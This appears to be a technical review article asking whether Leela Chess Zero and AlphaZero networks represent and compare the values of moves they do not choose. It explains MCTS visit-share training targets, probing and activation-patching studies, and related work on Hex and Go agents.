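# Do Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero networks score the moves they reject?

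## What would it mean for a chess network to score a move it rejects?

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI research subsidiary, that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero is its open-source successor in chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) ranks Leela just behind Stockfish in many computer competitions and reports that it has also beaten Stockfish in tournaments. Both programs pair a neural network with a search that tries out lines of play. The network also works without the search. In a single pass over a position, it gives every legal move a probability, and the most probable move is usually a good one. It is much less obvious what the network computes in that pass about the less probable moves.

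*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a position in which White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 covers that square and no black piece can recapture. BT4, a recent Leela network, gave this move a probability of 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7, and all other moves shared the remaining 9%. Going by these probabilities alone, BT4 would take on g7 and miss the mate.

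The mate is therefore a *rejected move*, a plausible legal move that does not get the highest probability. BT4 had clearly computed something about it, since 28.8% is far more than a pointless move receives. But we can't tell from the output alone whether BT4 worked out that the king has no escape or used a rule of thumb that queen captures next to a king tend to be good.

### The network and the search around it

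AlphaZero's network has one body and two outputs. The body turns a position into a large set of internal numbers, its *activations*, which two small modules use to compute the outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for every legal move. The *value head* estimates the outcome from the current position, as a single expected result in AlphaZero and as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss in Leela. Neither head gives a value for each move. Getting that value requires making the move on the board and running the network again on the new position.

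The search does this over and over. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the version that Leela uses, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*. It grows a tree of positions from the current one, and for each move in each of these positions it stores three numbers: the policy head's probability *P*, the number of visits so far *N*, and the mean value *Q* of everything the search has found below that move. Every round starts at the current position and follows, at each step, the move with the largest

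$$Q + \frac{c\,P\sqrt{T}}{1+N}$$

where *T* is the number of visits to all the moves in that position together, and *c* is a factor that grows slowly as visits accumulate. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term gives a turn to moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has hardly tried. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the win probability minus the loss probability travels back up the path into the averages, changing sign at every move because the players alternate. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

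The full engine thus scores the moves it rejects. Each move that the search has tried has a value and a visit count, which anyone can print. The policy head is trained to match each move's share of the visits, and the value head is trained to predict the result of the game. The policy head's training target is therefore the outcome of a comparison between moves. This gives some reason to suspect that the network has learned to compare moves internally, but little more, because it could learn to reproduce the outcome without making the comparison.

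Most of the experiments use a Leela network labeled T82. ("Leela" on its own means the network without search; the program with search is "the engine".) Older Leela networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. T82 is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with the 64 squares of the board in place of words. It keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each square and updates all 64 vectors through 15 layers. Together, these vectors are called the *residual stream*.

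In each layer, 24 *attention heads* first move information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table of *attention weights*, in which the entry for squares A and B sets how much of the information at B flows to A. A small feed-forward network then processes each square's vector separately. There are 360 heads across all the layers, each with 4,096 weights in its table, so one position produces about 1.5 million attention weights. T82 also has an unusual component called smolgen, which compresses the whole board into a summary and uses it to adjust every head's table, so that a head can link different squares in different kinds of position.

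After the last layer, the value head uses the vectors of all 64 squares, but the policy head computes a move's number from only two, those of the square the piece leaves (the *source square*) and the square it lands on (the *target square*). Whatever the network has computed about a move must therefore reach those two squares by the end, which gives researchers a first guess about where to look.

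Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, put T82 at 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues put it at about 95 million. No result depends on the difference. The original network takes in the seven preceding positions of the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work without them, because their method uses artificial positions that have no history, and they found no loss of strength. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original. BT4, the network that missed the mate, is larger. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) lists 15 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 32 heads per layer. BT4 shares T82's square-by-square design, but findings about T82 may not hold for BT4.

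Such a network can play well above the level of most amateurs on its own. Jenner and colleagues point to a Lichess bot that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than T82, and reached ratings above 2600. When Sandmann and colleagues put T82 itself on the site, its ratings ended up between 2099 and 2306 depending on the time control, though it played only other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random. Chess at that level normally involves calculation, which is why the inside of the network is interesting.

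### How to read and disturb the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one fact from the activations, for instance where a piece will land two moves from now. If it succeeds, the fact is present in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. However, the probe may be computing the fact itself instead of reading it from the network. To check this, researchers usually train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and see how much worse it does. The network may also contain a fact but never use it. Erik Jenner, the lead author of the 2024 study, told Filan in the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that he would distrust any claim about the mechanism based on probing results alone.

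Researchers have to interfere with the network to find out what it uses. Jenner and colleagues illustrate their main method with a puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must capture the knight with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. A *move* here is one turn by one side, so the rook move is the 3rd move. The sequence of best play for both sides is the *principal variation*.

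*Activation patching* uses two versions of such a position, the original and a "corrupted" copy with one small change that spoils the winning move. The experimenter runs the network on both, then runs it on the original again, this time replacing the vector for one square at one layer with the corresponding vector from the corrupted copy. The remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the replaced vector held information that the network needed and that differed between the two boards.

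The results of patching depend on the choice of corruption. A crude one, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks g6, would show only that the network detects attacked squares. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered boards per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or shifting one piece. They kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the best move below 10% while barely changing the output of a far weaker network with 390,000 parameters. The change should then matter only to a computation that the weak network cannot do. Cruz (2025) notes in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that patching can still miss an effect that several components share, because replacing any one of them leaves the others in place.

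*Ablation* is a blunter method, in which the experimenter sets a component to zero and watches the output. The component can be as small as one attention weight. Zeroing that weight cuts the flow of information from one square to another in one head and leaves the rest of the network alone. (Heads are named by layer and number, so L12H12, the head that comes up most often, is head 12 in layer 12.) Any damage to a network can hurt its play, so the result means little without a comparison. Jenner told Filan that removing the direction a probe had found from the activations often spoiled Leela's play, but so did arbitrary changes. The team had a much better control for the single attention weight: they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights all at once and compared the results.

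The size of an effect usually comes in *log odds*. For a move with probability *p* these are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

One of the patching experiments by Jenner and colleagues lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which divides the odds by about 6.6. A move at 50% has log odds of 0, so this drop takes it to −1.88, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13, or 13%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to 58%, or from 5% to 0.8%. Log odds are particularly useful for rejected moves because a fall from 5% to 0.8% looks trivial in percentage points, even though the odds shrink by the same factor as in the other two cases.

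The last tool, the *logit lens*, takes the activations after a middle layer and sends them to the policy head as if the network ended there. This yields a complete list of move probabilities for every layer. The policy head gives each move a raw number, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Because each layer in T82 rescales the residual stream after adding to it, Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. The policy head learned to read only the last layer, so an odd list from any earlier layer may reflect only a difference in format, though a sensible list is hard to get by accident.

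### From no trace to a compared value

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes the textbook procedure for choosing a move: list the candidate moves, calculate the positions that follow from each, evaluate those positions, and pick the move with the best result. Klein adds that humans rarely follow these steps in order, but that computers do exactly that. The possible answers to the question about rejected moves differ in how much of this procedure has a counterpart inside the network.

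In the weakest case, the network might not represent the rejected move at all. Something about the position would push one move to the top, and the probabilities of the others would be incidental. A rejected move's having a probability doesn't refute this, since the policy head produces one for every legal move. The evidence for it would be that strong alternatives and blunders receive similarly low probabilities, that probes find nothing about either, and that disturbing the squares involved changes nothing. These are all failures to find something, and a better probe might succeed, so this possibility is easier to refute than to establish. BT4's 28.8% for the mate already counts against it in that one position.

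A rejected move might instead get *an output number and nothing more*. The number would be informative, but based only on how the move looks now. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which is often strong and which a network could score highly for its geometry alone. We would then expect better moves to get higher numbers than worse ones, but we would not expect the numbers to depend on what comes next. Suppose Leela had ranked another move above knight to g6. A small change to the board that ruined only the rook's mate on h4, and left the knight move looking just as attractive, would not change the knight move's number.

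If the network *works out the consequences* of the rejected move, that change should matter. The activations would represent the rook's arrival on h4 even though Leela does not play the move that leads there, and the odds of the knight move would depend on it. To show this, a probe would have to recover the later moves of the rejected line, and patching or ablation at h4 would have to lower the odds of the knight move more than the same treatment of other squares does. Researchers have found this pattern in many tactical positions for the moves Leela chooses, but that doesn't establish that the network works out rejected moves as fully.

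The strongest possibility is that the network gives the rejected move a value and compares it with the values of other moves. Such a value tracks how well the move turns out, on the same scale for every type of move, from a quiet king move to a queen sacrifice. A comparison is a step inside the network that takes two of these values and gives a result that depends on which is larger. The evidence would be that a probe can read a quantity for each move, and that changing this quantity for one move affects what the network computes about another.

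That last requirement is stricter than it looks, because the softmax imitates a comparison at no cost. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so if one falls the others rise. In BT4's position, let the pawn capture's logit drop until its probability is practically zero, and hold every other logit fixed. The mate then rises from 28.8% to about 45%, and becomes the network's choice, although nothing about the mate has changed. Log odds do not escape the problem. For a move *m* with logit *z* they equal

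$$z_m - \ln\sum_{k\neq m} e^{z_k}$$

and the second term contains every rival.

Filan suggested to Jenner an experiment on a position with two routes to mate, one by a knight and one by a rook, in which the network chooses the knight. The experimenter would block the network's internal representation of the later knight mate and see whether it switches to the rook move. A switch would be good evidence that the knight move's number depended on its follow-up. It would not be evidence that the network compares the two moves, because they would also swap places if the network computed their numbers separately.

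Two other observations would be harder to explain away. One is a change in the rook move's logit relative to the logits of unrelated moves, since the softmax takes logits as input and cannot alter them. The other is a value head output that stays high when an experimenter disables either one of two winning moves alone, but collapses when both are disabled. A position with two winning moves is still won if one is removed, so this pattern would suggest that the network computes something like a maximum over moves.

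### Looking ahead without searching

"Planning" can mean both working out consequences and comparing values, which human players often do together. The chess studies distinguish the two. *Look-ahead* means that the network represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues reserve *search* for comparing several lines of play, which they say they did not test.

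Jenner described to Filan two algorithms that would both count as look-ahead. In the first, the network starts from an attractive future move, such as the rook's mate on h4, and finds the present move that prepares it. In the second, it finds good follow-ups to several possible moves and uses them to evaluate those moves. Only the second has to consider moves that the network ends up rejecting, and the 2024 experiments cannot tell the two algorithms apart. A network could also do something in between, which would be look-ahead on two lines but not search. It would follow the lines in parallel, score each line's first move separately, and compare the scores only in the softmax.

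Researchers who study learned optimisation, also called mesa-optimisation, care about the difference because a network that generates options and ranks them by an internal criterion is running its own optimiser. Jenner and colleagues mention this as a possible source of new risks. Jenner told Filan that a general method for detecting and locating such internal planning would show which models can do it and where to intervene.

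## Do the output probabilities already score every legal move?

The policy head gives every legal move a number, but how much we can learn about a move from that number depends on how the head computes it and what the network was trained to match.

### From two squares to one number

In T82, two small networks, which Jenner and colleagues describe as sharing their first layer, turn each square's final vector into two new vectors of the same length. The vector *u* serves when a piece leaves the square, and the vector *w* serves when a piece lands on it. The logit of a move from square *s* to square *t* is the dot product of the two:

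$$z_{s\to t} = u_s\cdot w_t = \sum_{i=1}^{768} u_{s,i}\,w_{t,i}$$

Doing this for every pair of squares fills a table of 64 by 64 logits. Most of the 4,096 entries don't correspond to a possible move. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, counts only 1,792 pairs that a queen or a knight could ever move between. Rarely are more than a few dozen of those legal moves in a given position. Leela sets the logits of all illegal moves to minus infinity, so their probabilities after the softmax are zero.

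Promotions need an extra step because a pawn that reaches the last rank can become any of four pieces. Newer Leela networks add a separate adjustment for each piece (Monroe, 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*).

The network can do this arithmetic without having analysed the move. Any two vectors have a dot product, and even a network with random weights would give every legal move a probability above zero.

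The head doesn't compare moves before the softmax either, so if Leela compares them earlier, it must do so in the 15 layers below. However, all moves of one piece use the same *u*, and all moves to one square use the same *w*. An experimenter who alters the vector of a knight's square will therefore shift the logits of all the knight's moves, and could easily mistake this for a link between the moves themselves.

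The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 5 to each of them leaves every probability unchanged, so training the policy head does not favor one level over another. The probabilities add up to 100% whether every move wins or every move loses. A probability therefore shows, at most, how a move compares with the others in the same position. A move at 30% in one position may be much worse than a move at 3% in another.

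### What the network learns to match

The target for each move is its share of the visits in a tree search. According to Jenner and colleagues, T82's developers trained it on searches that an earlier network had guided. Haque and colleagues (2021) describe the same practice in older Leela networks, where the "J" networks learned from the games of the self-taught "T" networks and became stronger than them. Monroe and colleagues trained a more recent network on games in which a transformer with 100 million parameters searched 600 positions per move, and the new network surpassed that transformer.

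If π*ₘ* is the share of visits that went to move *m*, and *pₘ* is the probability from the policy head, the loss for one position is the *cross-entropy*

$$L = -\sum_m \pi_m \ln p_m$$

which is smallest when the two distributions are identical. Differentiating it with respect to a move's logit gives *pₘ* − π*ₘ*. Each training step therefore lowers the logits of moves with too much probability and raises the logits of moves with too little, in proportion to the error. This applies to every legal move, including the ones the search abandoned.

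The number of visits a move gets depends on how well it turned out in the search. In Braun's example, a network at first prefers a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of that move, and gives more of its visits to a safer one. The network's training target therefore reflects a consequence of the rejected move.

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, by Grill and colleagues (2020), makes this relationship exact. The search's selection rule, which researchers call *PUCT*, picks the move with the largest *Q* + *cP*√*T*/(1 + *N*), where *N* counts the move's own visits and *T* the visits to all moves. *P*, the probability from the guiding network, is the move's *prior*. Grill and colleagues credit every move with one extra visit, to avoid dividing by zero. With *k* legal moves, a move's share is then π = (1 + *N*)/(*k* + *T*),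 and the quantity above becomes

$$Q + \lambda\,\frac{P}{\pi}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{T}}{k+T}$$

Suppose this quantity is higher for one move than for the rest. The search visits that move, its share π grows, and the quantity falls. Visits keep going to whichever move is ahead until all moves are at about the same level, which we can call α. Setting *Q* + λ*P*/π equal to α and solving for the share gives

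$$\pi = \frac{\lambda P}{\alpha - Q}$$

The level α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1, and it is always higher than the highest *Q*. Grill and colleagues prove that each choice the search makes moves the visit shares towards the values this formula gives.

In an example position with three legal moves, λ is 0.1, roughly its value for 600 visits if *c* is 2.5. *Q* ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Solving for α gives about 0.537.

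| Move | Prior *P* | Value *Q* | Calculation | Visit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 / 0.337 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 / 0.037 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.01 / 0.937 | 0.01 |

The guiding network gave A the highest prior, but the search found B to be better, and B ends up with most of the visits. A network that learns from this position must raise B's probability and lower those of A and C. Someone who knew the priors, λ and α could recover each move's value from its share of the visits, since *Q* = α − λ*P*/π. The targets therefore contain the values of rejected moves, but the policy head learns only the share, which combines the value with the prior.

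### Habit mixed with worth

If all three moves had the same *Q*, the formula would return the priors unchanged. A would get 60% of the visits and C 10%, even though the search had found no difference between them. So a rejected move with 10% of the visits can be as good as the chosen one.

In practice, the search slightly exaggerates such a preference. According to the documentation of KataGo, an open-source Go program in the AlphaZero tradition, this happens because of the "+1" in the denominator of PUCT and because visits come in whole numbers. With 20 equally good moves and 600 visits, a move with a prior of 60% gets about 61.8% of the visits, a move at 1% gets about 0.9%, and a move below 0.16% gets none. KataGo's developers counteract this by flattening the priors a little before each search.

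The same share can also come from very different values. In the example, A gets its 18% with a prior of 0.6 and a *Q* of 0.2. At the same α, a move with a prior of 0.1 would need a *Q* of 0.48 to get 18%. You can't tell from the 18% alone whether a move is familiar and mediocre or unfamiliar and nearly as good as B.

Repeated training changes the probabilities further. In AlphaZero's training loop, the network learns the visit shares and then supplies them as priors for the next search. If the values in the example stay the same, a second round lowers A from 18% to about 5% and C from 1% to 0.1%. A started at 60%, and its value was 0.2 throughout. The priors in T82's targets came from another network, so T82 partly learned to reproduce that network's priors.

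The network also has to predict the search's result from the position alone. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* points out that the best moves to search are not always the moves most likely to win. Some types of move usually fail but are excellent often enough to be worth searching. With cross-entropy, the best prediction is the average of the possible targets. For example, suppose a kind of sacrifice works in one position out of ten, where it gets 80% of the visits, and gets 5% in the other nine. A network that can identify the type but can't distinguish the cases should give it 12.5% every time. A solid second-best move might also get 12.5%. BT4's 28.8% for the mate on h7 could be an average of this kind, since a search would have registered the mate the first time it tried the move.

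A small network reproduces only a limited part of the information that searches produce about alternative moves. Braun's network, which has only 6.3 million parameters and was trained on searches of 300 to 800 visits, gives a rough idea of how much. Its rating is about 1,660 when it plays from the policy head alone, about 2,460 with 100 visits per move, and about 2,920 with 1,000.

Monroe and colleagues measured the gap for Leela by choosing moves in two ways. The first was to play the move with the highest probability. The second was to compare values explicitly, by running the network on the position after each legal move and playing the move that the value head rated best. The second method raised the share of chess puzzles solved from 93.5% to 97.2% for their transformer, and from 82.1% to 92.5% for an older convolutional Leela network. For AlphaZero's network, Monroe lists a rise from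 61.0% to 82.1%. The explicit comparison should do better, because it takes about 20 times as much computation and looks one move further ahead. The more interesting result is that the gap has narrowed from 21 percentage points for AlphaZero's network to under 4 for the transformer. Newer policy heads come close to an explicit comparison in choosing the top move, although the gap is also smaller because the newer networks solve most of the puzzles by either method. None of these figures measure how well the policy head ranks the moves further down.

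### Bad moves and terrible moves

The formula distinguishes between good moves much better than between bad ones. If B's value in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.4, B's share falls from 81% to 74% and A's rises from 18% to 25%. If C's value drops five times as far, from −0.4 to −0.9, its share only falls from 1.07% to 0.70%. In a search of 600 visits, C would get four visits instead of six, although it has gone from bad to almost certainly losing.

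This difference barely affects the loss. If a network predicts the shares for the bad C when C is in fact terrible, its cross-entropy rises by 0.0007. The total policy loss of Monroe's small test networks at the end of training is between 0.31 and 0.35, hundreds of times as much. Such small errors add up over millions of positions, so the network may still learn something from them, but it reduces the loss far more by predicting the shares of the top few moves accurately.

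For moves with low priors, even this weak signal disappears. If C's prior is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the formula assigns it about 0.01% of the visits, or a sixteenth of one visit. The search normally never tries the move, so its target is exactly zero whether its value is −0.4 or −0.9, and training pushes its probability down either way. Grill and colleagues list as one weakness of AlphaZero's method that the search can improve on the prior only for moves it has sampled at least once.

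Good moves can also get few visits if their priors are low. If C had a prior of 0.001 and were as good as B, the formula would give it fewer than two visits out of 600. The notes to an experimental version of the Leela Chess Zero engine list two positions in which the search hardly examines a strong move because its prior is too low. Its developers added an option that treats the top three moves as if each had a prior of at least 5%. Without such a correction, when the search overlooks a move, the next network learns to give that move a low probability too. A very low probability is therefore weaker evidence that a move is bad than a high probability is that a move is good.

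The formula is also only approximate. Grill and colleagues show that, if the values stay constant during the search, each visit share is within (*k* − 1)/(*k* + *T*) of the formula's prediction, where *k* is the number of legal moves and *T* is the number of visits. For 20 legal moves and 600 visits, this bound is 3.1 percentage points. An error of that size would be small for a move with 81% of the visits, but it is larger than the share of most rejected moves. Real searches may be much closer to the formula than the bound guarantees, but shares of 1% or less are too small to infer values from reliably.

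AlphaZero-style training mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search, which gives some overlooked moves a chance. According to an estimate in KataGo's documentation, on a full-size Go board this amounts to picking about ten moves at random and giving each a prior of about 2.5%. But the noise also adds visits to moves regardless of their merit, and a network that learns to predict these visits spreads some probability over the whole board. KataGo's developers therefore remove such visits from the training targets.

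With that correction, even very small probabilities are informative. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older network missed the correct move, giving it 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. In all three, almost every other arbitrary move got an even lower probability. The developers report that the vast majority of blind spots they have looked at follow this pattern, and KataGo now directs half of its noise towards moves that the network rates low but well above the rest. This evidence comes from positions inspected by hand in Go, where many legal moves are obviously pointless. It shows that a network can rank a rejected move above pointless moves while giving it almost no chance of being played. The network might still rank the move higher only because it resembles moves that are often good.

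### Extra outputs in newer networks

T82 has one policy head and one value head. The developers added more heads from its successor BT3 onwards. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) dates BT3 to October 2023 and BT4 to February 2024. Jung's *Parameter für BT3 auf einer GPU* (2023) relays a description from the project's chat server that lists three policy heads and three value heads. All the heads read from the same body, so a training target for one head can change what the body computes for the others.

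The *soft* policy head matters most for rejected moves. Its target is the usual set of visit shares, flattened. Monroe gives the setting as a temperature of 4, which means raising each share to the power of 1/4 and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^{\text{soft}}_m = \frac{\pi_m^{1/4}}{\sum_k \pi_k^{1/4}}$$

In the three-move example, the shares of 81%, 18% and 1% become 49%, 34% and 17%. Making C terrible instead of bad now lowers its target from 16.7% to 15.3%, a much larger drop in percentage points than the one from 1.07% to 0.70%. Monroe also multiplies the soft loss by 8. Confusing the two versions of C then adds about 0.006 to the soft loss, compared with 0.0007 to the ordinary one.

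Training therefore rewards BT3 and its successors more than T82 for tracking how bad the rejected moves are. This reward is still modest, since Monroe notes that the soft loss remains small next to the main policy loss despite its weight. The soft target also adds no new information, because it is a rescaled copy of the visit shares. It has the same mixture of prior and value, and a move without visits stays at zero because zero to the power of 1/4 is zero.

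The *optimistic* policy head, an idea from KataGo, raises the probability of moves that might be exceptionally strong. The notes to the experimental Leela engine recommend it for play and put the gain at about 20 rating points in long games. Overstating these long shots helps a search, but it makes the probabilities a worse measure of how good a move is. A rejected move in BT3 can have three different probabilities from the same pass, one for each policy head, so a probability from one of these networks means little unless we know which head produced it.

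The additional value heads all evaluate the position as a whole and have no entries for individual legal moves. Monroe describes one that predicts the result of the game, one that predicts the search's own estimate of the position, and one that predicts an average of the estimates over roughly the next six moves. The last two also predict how large their own error will be. BT5, an even newer network, loads in the same multi-head format, according to a log in the forum thread *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (2025). However, Monroe and colleagues describe their 2026 models as having only a policy head and a value head.

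Braun's network has an auxiliary head that relates more closely to a move's consequences. It predicts the visit shares of the opponent's search after the move, which encourages the network to represent likely replies. But the game continues only with the move the program played, so the head never gets a training target for replies to rejected moves.

A network can be built to output a value for each move. In *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Gao, Müller and Hayward proposed one that outputs a policy, a value for the position, and a value for each available move. They trained it on the same games as a two-head network. Monroe and Jung list no such output among Leela's heads. If T82 or BT4 computes a value for a move it rejects, it learned to do so without being trained to output one, because the value helped it predict visits or results.

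## What do probes of AlphaZero and its Go and Hex relatives show about moves not played?

The Ruy Lopez is a chess opening in which White brings a bishop to b5 on the third turn. Black's two main replies are knight to f6 and pawn to a6, and many experts now consider them equally good. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In this position, the four policy heads gave the following probabilities:

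| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network gives a very low probability to a move that two of the others give a high probability. So a move with a probability of 2% can be one of the two best on the board. If the network represents that move's quality, the evidence must be in its activations.

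### Captures and threats in AlphaZero

Most of the study consists of probes for human chess concepts. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Some of the concepts come from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation adds up separate scores for material, king safety, threats and so on. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. For each concept, they trained a linear probe at each of the network's 20 layers on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and repeated this for snapshots of the network from different stages of its training. Each layer holds 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a penalty on the weights makes it use only a few of the numbers.

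A probe scores 1 if it predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The probe for Stockfish's total score gets above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network has completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Early in training the probe's score is very low, so the later high score comes from what the network has learned to compute.

Several concepts concern moves that nobody has made yet: whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, and how serious the threats on the board are, as scored by Stockfish. The longer 2021 version of the study reports high accuracy for the first two and lower accuracy for the third. These probes get only the activations from the current position, so the network must have computed something about possible moves before they are played. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the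 network looks at least one move ahead.

This is still weak evidence about rejected moves. Capturing a queen is usually right, and the network usually does it. The probe's training data mix positions where the capture is good with positions where it is a mistake, so a good average score could come mostly from the first group. A better test would use only positions where the network could capture the queen but plays another move.

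The mate threat is more relevant because it affects many rejected moves. If the opponent threatens mate, almost every move that ignores the threat loses at once, so a network that has detected the threat could mark down thirty moves together without following any of them individually. But the probe recovers only whether the position contains a mate threat, not which moves allow the mate.

McGrath and colleagues found another sign of look-ahead in the errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score. They examined the worst 0.05% of these errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore the recapture because its search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's activations seem to include it already. But the network would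 almost certainly play that recapture, so this is again weak evidence about the moves it rejects.

*Non-negative matrix factorisation*, a method that doesn't start from human concepts, gives the closest thing to a score for individual moves. In each layer, it approximates the 256 numbers on each square as a weighted sum of 36 patterns. Each pattern's weights can be drawn as a heat map on the board. One pattern in the first layer marks squares that a piece can reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. AlphaZero's convolutions pass information between neighboring squares, so the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's move across the board. A pattern in the third layer shows how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square.

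In another pattern, the weights appear to be higher on squares where the current player has a better move. In one position it highlights d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended. If this reading is right, the network scores moves by their target squares, including moves it won't choose. But the pattern may mark only valuable pieces that can be captured. The team interpreted these maps by looking at 50 random positions, and they caution that this kind of interpretation needs a quantitative test. One test could compare the weight on each target square with the value a search finds for the move. Most patterns in the later layers, where the final choice forms, remain unexplained.

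These results don't show that the network uses what the probes find. McGrath and colleagues explain why it is hard to test this by changing the board. If a queen stands between its own king and an attacking piece, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so an experimenter can't remove the possible capture of the queen without changing something else.

### Patterns and consequences in Hex and Go

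In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom and White the left edge to the right, and pieces never move or leave the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested a 9-by-9 AlphaZero agent for nine patterns that Hex players learn to recognize. The simplest is the *bridge*, in which two pieces of the same color have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't break the connection.

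The team trained probes on 2,500 boards for each pattern. They then trained the same probes on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way, which preserved the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They subtracted the accuracy on the shuffled boards from the accuracy on the originals. They also built 100 boards per pattern on which the agent wins if it answers the opponent's attack correctly and loses otherwise. By the end of training, probes could read the patterns from the activations, and the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win.

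The agent can store a bridge's consequences two moves later along with its shape, as human players do ("if they go here, I go there"). It then only needs to recognize four cells in the right arrangement, which requires no calculation. Success with bridges therefore shows that the network has useful knowledge about replies, but doesn't show whether it can work out the consequences of a move in an arrangement it hasn't memorized.

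The layers where probes work best give a small clue. Probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when it formed the last link in a chain between the edges, and in the middle layers when it was only useful for later. Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The network may need more layers to detect the last link because it must check the whole chain, or the last link may be represented near the output because it determines the next move.

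In their training curves, the output for the correct move stood out from the others by more than one standard deviation well before the agent could reliably use the pattern. So for a while, the correct move had a raised score, but another move often still scored higher. The search also passed the tests earlier in training than the policy head did, as expected, since the policy head learns from the search.

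The agent did worse with *dead cells*, which can't affect the outcome no matter who fills them. At the end of training, it still filled a dead cell in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the result stays the same. A network trained on search results and game outcomes may therefore fail to mark a move as pointless, even when a human player would reject it immediately.

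Ladders would be a stricter test than bridges. In Go, a *ladder* is a chase in which the attacker leaves a threatened group of stones only one way out at each turn, so the group zigzags across the board. The group escapes if there is a friendly stone in its path; otherwise, the player who ran loses a much larger group. The first move of the escape looks the same in both cases, but its value depends on a stone that may be on the far side of the board. A researcher could move that stone and check whether the move's logit changes.

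Go programs have had trouble with ladders. Lovering and colleagues cite observers who thought AlphaZero, despite its strength, could not fully foresee where a ladder would lead. They also cite an analysis which found that ELF OpenGo, a similar program, had only partly mastered ladders. A network can evidently be strong overall and still misjudge a move whose consequences are far away. Hex also has ladders, but they are weak evidence here because they run along the edge in only a few possible arrangements, and the probes detected them almost as easily on the shuffled boards.

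Lovering and colleagues did not interfere with the activations, so they can't connect what a probe finds to what the agent plays.

### Directions that separate good lines from bad ones

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used rejected moves directly. They wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and teach them to grandmasters. They assumed that when AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to another, a concept such as piece activity or king safety explains the preference, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the activations.

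They first run the search from a starting position and take its best line. Then they pick an inferior line from the same search tree, with a value at least 0.2 lower, clearly fewer visits, or both. They follow both lines for 5 or 10 moves and run the network on every position along the way. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations in one layer after *t* moves of the best line, and $z_t^-$ for those after *t* moves of the inferior line, the concept is the vector *v* that solves

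$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t\le T$$

The quantity to minimize is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, which keeps most of them at zero. The constraint requires the best line to score at least as high as the inferior one at every step. For concepts that the player wants to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. In longer lines, Schut and colleagues add further constraints from inferior lines that leave the best line after one or more moves. (As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum, so the actual computation must also require some minimum gap.)

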